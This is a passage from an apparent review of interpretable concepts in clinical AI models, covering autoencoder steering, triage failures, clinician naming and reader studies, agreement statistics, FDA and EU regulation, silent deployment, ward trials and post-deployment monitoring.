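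That figure has no clear meaning, because it subtracts 45%, the share of hazards detected at one threshold, from 0.982, which is an AUC. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the source of the text, since physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. Calling every physician-written case a hazard would by itself give an AUC of about 0.83.

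The attempts to correct the missed hazards are more informative. Besides Qwen, Basu and colleagues used Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named concepts.

| Change made to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, autoencoder features for hazards strengthened | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, strong push from "missed" towards "detected" | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
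| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Steerling's hazard concepts did no better than random ones. The push in the second row worked best, but the researchers had calculated its direction from the same 144 hazards they tried to correct, so it would probably do worse on new cases. The zero for autoencoder features is weak evidence against the method in general, because the researchers trained this autoencoder on only 400 cases. An average of 1,455 of its features were also active on each token, compared with 64 in CAST, so its features may not isolate any concept well enough to steer with.

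In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where the information is lost. They gave three models 60 descriptions of symptoms and asked how urgently each patient needed care. They requested a letter from A to D in one version of the prompt and allowed a free answer in the other. Free answers raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen3-8B also did slightly worse with free answers, but the difference could be due to chance.

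The format barely changed how the models encoded the description. Under both formats, a linear classifier could predict from the description's tokens whether the patient needed emergency care, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. At the last token before the answer letter, the AUC was 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 for Qwen. The three medical features that the researchers tracked in each model were inactive at that last token. In the Gemma models, features tied to the answer instructions produced most of the measurable push towards a letter.

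This suggests that the problem arises when the model turns its reading of the case into an answer. The order of the options was part of the problem for Gemma 4B, since shuffling them raised its accuracy to 69.8%. Qwen's results complicate this explanation. Just before the letter, the classifier could no longer detect urgency better than chance, yet Qwen answered at least as well with letters as in free text. The information must have reached the answer in a form that the classifier missed, perhaps because Qwen's autoencoder lost about a third of the variation in the embeddings. Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn that a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a classifier can read. When they altered features linked to the format, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed.

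A similar gap appears in the written reasoning of newer and larger models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. This often happened when guidelines allowed several treatments and the model's response was to request more information instead of choosing one. Finding these errors doesn't require an autoencoder, because the correct step and the conflicting decision both appear in the text.

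### Detecting, correcting and explaining

Finding a feature is a good reason to investigate a model. Margetis (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describes autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after training, which can suggest how it might fail but can't establish that a recommendation is safe. For example, the race feature pointed to an association that nobody could have read from the written explanations, but it couldn't show whom the association would harm in a given task. Ahsan and Wallace had to change the patient's race in the case itself to find that out. The larger model was less likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, while the smaller one was more likely to.

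A feature that reveals a bias may account for only a small part of it, so correcting the model requires further evidence. The correction should work on realistic cases, leave correct answers unchanged and work better than adding an instruction to the prompt or cleaning the input. CAST comes closest to meeting these criteria, but it still needs to be tested at another hospital.

Explaining one decision requires an accurate name for each feature and a faithful score for its contribution. CAST estimates how much each feature contributed to a patient's predicted risk by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient of the prediction along its direction. On 30 notes, the rankings almost matched those from removing the features one at a time, with an average correlation of 0.976. The estimated sizes of the contributions were less accurate, with an average relative error of 0.38.

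The names are less reliable. Among the features that raise the predicted risk of death, Mu and Chen list number 6730 as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. But their fuller description refers only to worsening symptoms, and the example passage lists a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which sounds like standard discharge advice about when to call the doctor. Gemini also matched the feature to a code for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, probably because the titles of both codes contain the word "exacerbation". A doctor reading this explanation could conclude that the model had found lung disease in a patient who had only been told to watch for a fever.

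## Testing concepts with clinicians before they rely on them

A concept can pass the technical checklist and still lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, so the next step is to test it with clinicians. These tests start with inexpensive exercises on old records and end with a trial on the wards. A concept that fails an early test doesn't go on to the later ones.

### The decision, the user and the harm

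The team first writes down who will use the concept, for which decision, and what harm an error would cause. For the invented ICU patient, the user might be the night doctor, who has to decide at hour 9 whether to replace vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Continuing it while the kidneys are failing may make them worse, but replacing it needlessly may leave the patient with a less suitable drug for her sepsis.

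These harms determine the risk at which the doctor should act:

threshold = harm of acting needlessly / (harm of acting needlessly + harm of failing to act).

If failing to act is four times as harmful as acting unnecessarily, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An explanation that moves a clinician's estimate from 15% to 25% therefore changes the treatment, but one that moves it from 45% to 50% doesn't, because both estimates are above the threshold. Test cases should include many patients near the threshold.

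A wrong concept can do harm even when the predicted risk is right. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 40% risk of kidney injury. A doctor who reads "dehydration" in the explanation will give fluids, while one who reads "congestion from heart failure" will give drugs that remove fluid. Either treatment could harm a patient who needed the other, and the mistake would not lower the model's AUC.

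### Do clinicians recognise the concept?

In blind naming, several clinicians separately review stays in which the feature is active, along with near misses, and each names the feature without knowing the name the language model chose. (The four clinicians who rated the TI-SAE names could see those names.) If one clinician writes "acute kidney injury", another "dialysis" and a third "recovery from heart surgery", the feature has no obvious clinical meaning. If they all agree, the examples have a clear common theme, although doctors with similar training could all choose the same wrong name.

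The intruder test can be used on a feature that has no name. A clinician sees five stays, four in which the feature is active and one in which it isn't, and picks the odd one out. A clinician who guessed would find about 4 intruders in 20 sets, and would find 8 or more only 3% of the time. The intruder should be similar to the other four stays, because otherwise the clinician may only have to spot the healthiest patient. A good score shows that the active stays have something visible in common, but that could be a ward routine instead of an illness.

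Shuffled names are the control here too. Suppose clinicians accept 26 of 30 real names as fitting their examples. If they accept only 5 of 30 shuffled names, the real names are informative, but if they accept 20, the names are so vague that they fit almost any sick patient.

### Why 83% agreement can mean little

Suppose two clinicians judge 30 names:

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
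|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| First rejects | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 4 | 30 |

They agree on 25 names, or 83%. But two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never look at the examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here

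*p*ₑ = (27/30 × 26/30) + (3/30 × 4/30) = 0.793,

so κ = (0.833 − 0.793) / (1 − 0.793), or about 0.19. At least one clinician rejected six of the names, and they agreed on only one of those. The team would have little idea which names to remove.

When almost every name passes, a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless. Kappa is also imprecise with only 30 names, and the usual approximation gives an interval from about −0.45 to 0.84. Planting wrong names helps with both problems. If both clinicians accept 13 names, both reject 12, and they still disagree on five, raw agreement is still 83%, but kappa rises to 0.67, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.93. Teams should publish the whole table, since kappa alone doesn't show how many names each rater accepted.

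### Can clinicians use the concept?

Clinicians can recognise a concept more easily than they can use it. To test whether they understand how the model uses its concepts, the team shows them a patient's concept values and asks whether the model will put her risk above or below 20%. It then changes one concept and asks which way the risk will move. A second group answers from the ordinary record for comparison, because a good doctor can often guess a model's output from medical knowledge alone. The concepts have helped only if the first group does better, especially on patients for whom the model is wrong.

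The next test is whether clinicians notice a wrong concept. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how hard this is, although its 705 participants were members of the public. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Some participants could change the six concepts that a concept bottleneck model displayed, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird.

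Participants changed 22% of the wrong email concepts and 9% of the correct ones. For the bird concepts, they changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. They evidently had some ability to find errors, but left two thirds of the wrong bird concepts in place even though the bird was on the screen. About a third of the participants never changed any concept, and the others changed roughly half of the wrong bird concepts. A doctor checking "worsening kidney function" against a day of laboratory results has a harder job than someone checking a concept against a bird on the screen.

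### A reader study with four arms

In a reader study, clinicians make decisions about past patients, so their mistakes harm nobody. The team assigns them at random to one of four arms:

| Arm | What clinicians see besides the record | What the arm adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The baseline |
| 2 | The predicted risk | Effect of the prediction |
| 3 | The predicted risk and the concepts | Effect of the concepts |
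| 4 | The same risk with deliberately wrong concepts | Whether clinicians check the concepts |

In arm 4, the team replaces some concepts with plausible alternatives, such as "cardiogenic shock" for "septic shock", and tells the clinicians afterwards. If clinicians accept the model's advice as readily in arm 4 as in arm 3, the concepts are reassuring them without helping them judge the advice.

All three AI arms also need some wrong predictions, because if the advice is always correct, participants can do well by agreeing with it every time. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

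The main measure should be appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, stresses that clinicians can fail in both directions. To measure it, the team has each clinician decide first without the AI and then again with it. Two rates matter:

- follow rate = the share of cases in which she switched to the right answer, when she was wrong at first and the model was right;
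- overrule rate = the share of cases in which she kept the right answer, when she was right at first and the model was wrong.

Suppose two doctors each see 100 cases. In 20 of them, the doctor's first answer is wrong and the model's is right. In another 10, the doctor's first answer is right and the model's is wrong. Dr A switches to the model's answer in 15 of the 20 and keeps her own in 4 of the 10, so she gains 15 correct decisions and loses 6. Dr B switches in 10 of the 20 and keeps his own in 9 of the 10, so he gains 10 and loses 1. Both end up with nine more correct decisions, but Dr A accepts most of the model's errors, so her decisions would suffer more if the model got worse.

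One drawback of asking clinicians for a first decision is that they may think harder than they would on a busy ward. Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from scans in three stages. They developed their own measure of appropriate reliance and highlighted how much clinicians varied.

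Stated trust is a poor substitute for measured accuracy. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, participants who changed concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, yet they rated the model lower when asked how it compares with a novice. The lower rating may have been justified, since they had seen the model's mistakes. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference.

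The number of participants needed depends mainly on the cases in which the model or its concepts are wrong. A study needs about 160 readings of these cases per arm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in clinicians' accuracy from 70% to 55%. If each clinician reads four such cases, each arm needs 40 clinicians, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

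### What studies of explanations have found

The best-known warning comes from a randomised study in *JAMA*, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 hospital clinicians received written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the predictions they saw came from a normal model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was at least 80. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays.

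| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were meant to expose the bias, but clinicians who saw them did only 2.2 points better with the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. A heat map marks the areas that influenced a model's output, but the doctor still has to work out why they mattered. A concept such as "advanced age" might have revealed the problem more clearly, but we can't tell from this study.

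Skin cancer studies have tested explanations that are closer to clinical concepts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that 116 clinicians had more trust and confidence when the AI's explanations used dermatologists' terms. Higher confidence is only useful if it goes with better decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study from 2025, measured the accuracy of 76 dermatologists who each diagnosed 16 images. Detailed explanations raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for melanomas and for harmless moles) by 2.8 percentage points over an AI without explanations, or about half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists also looked longer at images when they disagreed with the AI.

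When AI helps clinicians, most of the benefit usually comes from its prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the important regions. Only the increase from adding predictions was statistically significant. The further 0.8-point increase may be real, but a study with separate groups would need around 26,000 readings in each to detect it. The surgeons also went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice could explain part of either increase.

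Bogani and colleagues have the closest match to the first three arms. Each participant classified ten items, of which the model got eight right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Prediction | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Prediction and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% | 89% |

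Showing people concepts along with the model's prediction did not make them significantly more accurate overall than showing the prediction alone, in either task. People working with the model did little better than the 80% they would have scored by copying its predictions.

The results were less clear when the model was wrong. Participants who saw fixed concepts correctly classified 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction. For the sparrows, the published averages imply accuracy of roughly 69% without AI, 55% with the prediction, 50% with fixed concepts and 60% with concepts that users could change. Those differences weren't significant, but there was no sign that concepts protected people from the model's errors in that task.

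Bogani and colleagues are more optimistic because sparrow participants who changed at least one concept reached 86%, significantly more than the 79% with the prediction alone. But the *p*-value was 0.049, and leaving out people who ignored the controls undoes the random assignment, since those who remain may have been more careful. They reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so greater care is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They advise using concepts that people can check easily, for decisions they find difficult, but "early organ failure" is much harder to check than a visible stripe.

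*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies that gave doctors a concept bottleneck, and it was small. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. The model showed them 22 skin signs, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the images. Seven participants made a total of 93 changes to the concepts, 14 of which altered the predicted diagnosis. Across this study and a larger one with a card game, the concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy, and sometimes created misplaced trust. Because all the doctors saw concepts, we can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of the AI in their results.

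*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of them. One of the 11 deliberately mixed correct and incorrect advice, and explanations helped clinicians accept the correct advice and reject the incorrect advice. Explanations can therefore improve reliance, but three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

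None of these studies tested concepts that a method had discovered without labels, and none included arm 4, correct predictions with deliberately wrong concepts.

### Validation or explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that hospitals should not rely on explanations to decide whether to trust a prediction about a patient. An explanation is a simplified account of the model and can be wrong. Even when it is accurate, the doctor has to interpret it, and she will tend to assume that the model used the same information she would have used. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Trust in models should likewise be based on thorough validation on different groups of patients. Ghassemi and colleagues still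 consider explanations useful for finding faults during development, which is how the clinical team working on HACHI used them when it spotted "brain bleed".

Clinicians often ask for more than validation. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) spoke to staff in intensive care and emergency medicine, who saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions and wanted to know when a model was likely to fail. Clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, also needed to know why the system had flagged a patient before deciding whether to act.

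Validation can't fully meet this need. A model may be right for 90% of patients and still be wrong for the one the doctor is treating. She may know something that isn't in the record, for instance that a nurse took the blood sample from a line that was running fluids. If the explanation names the concept that depends on this sample, she can discount it. This argument holds only if doctors notice such errors, and so far the evidence that they do is weak.

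An explanation can also persuade a doctor whether or not it is true. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that, given a plausible explanation, "obviously I would have to rethink". That is a sensible reaction to a colleague, who can usually answer questions about her reasoning, but a doctor can't question a misnamed feature. Ghassemi and colleagues are therefore right that the prediction should be validated first. The concepts then need their own test. Clinicians' wish for explanations is a good reason to run that test but can't replace it, and arm 4 is its most important part.

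### What regulators require

US law makes a similar distinction. Decision-support software is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that a professional can independently review the basis of its advice and so doesn't rely mainly on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued by the US regulator FDA on 29 January, recommends providing a plain-language description of the algorithm, its data and its validation, and relevant facts about the patient, such as missing inputs. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

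Named concepts might help with such a review, since the FDA wants advice to depend on information whose meaning the user can understand independently, but untested names would be a weak basis for it. Even good concepts would not exempt an urgent ICU alarm from device rules, because the FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis of a critical, time-sensitive decision. It lists software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action, as an example of a device. In contrast, it does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant from clinical characteristics and published evidence. Software that analyses medical images fails another of the four criteria, so concepts from X-rays or CT scans remain part of a device however clear they are.

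*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices. It requires providers to enable the people who oversee such a system to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a system too much. The article doesn't specify how to test whether they can do so. A study that shows clinicians some wrong predictions and wrong concepts would be much better evidence of this than a warning in the manual.

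These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed by their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cobalt, a law firm, lists medical devices under the later date. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rules may change again. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), a European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the medical-device rules the main framework.

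### Silent running

Written cases leave out much of what a doctor sees at the bedside. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* gives visible distress and skin changes as examples. The team should therefore run the model silently before it influences anyone's care, meaning it processes live records while staff see none of its output.

Silent running shows whether the data arrive in time, how often the model would raise an alarm, and whether the concepts are still correct on new patients. Suppose the "acute kidney injury" concept is active in 200 patients and chart reviewers confirm 150 of them. The concept is then right three times in four when it is active. The reviewers also need to read a random sample of charts where it was inactive to find cases it missed. Silent running suits the clinicians in the HIV study, who wanted to use the AI gradually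 and alongside their own judgement, but it can't show how doctors will respond to the output.

### A trial on the wards

Only a prospective trial can show whether patients benefit. It should compare usual care, predictions alone and predictions with concepts, and measure the harms that the team wrote down at the start. A doctor who has learned from the concepts can't forget them for her next patient, so it is better to randomise doctors or wards than individual patients. This costs statistical power. The trial needs more patients by a factor of

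1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of one doctor's patients are. With 50 patients each and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 would if the team had randomised them individually.

Each stage has its own reporting guideline. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or validate a prediction model, DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in live care, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. Teams that use discovered concepts should also report how they named them, which names failed, and what happened when the concepts were wrong.

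### Monitoring and retraining

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of kidney injury, and their doctors prevent half of the injuries. Only 20 patients are injured, so the model appears to have doubled the true risk. If the team adjusts the model to fit these data, it will rate similar patients as fairly safe and stop warning doctors about them. Regular chart reviews of the concepts are less vulnerable to this problem, because a concept such as "creatinine is rising" can be true whether or not the doctor then prevents an injury.

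Retraining can change a concept without changing its name. Few of FlatASCEND's features reappeared when training began from a new random start, so a team can't assume that an old name still fits. It should keep a fixed set of reference patients and run both versions on them. Suppose a concept is active in 100 of 500 patients under each version, but only 60 are the same people. The versions agree on 84% of patients, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.5, and 40 of the 100 patients who had the concept under the old version no longer have it. The team should repeat blind naming and the intruder test for such a concept, and the ward should keep using the old version until the new one passes.
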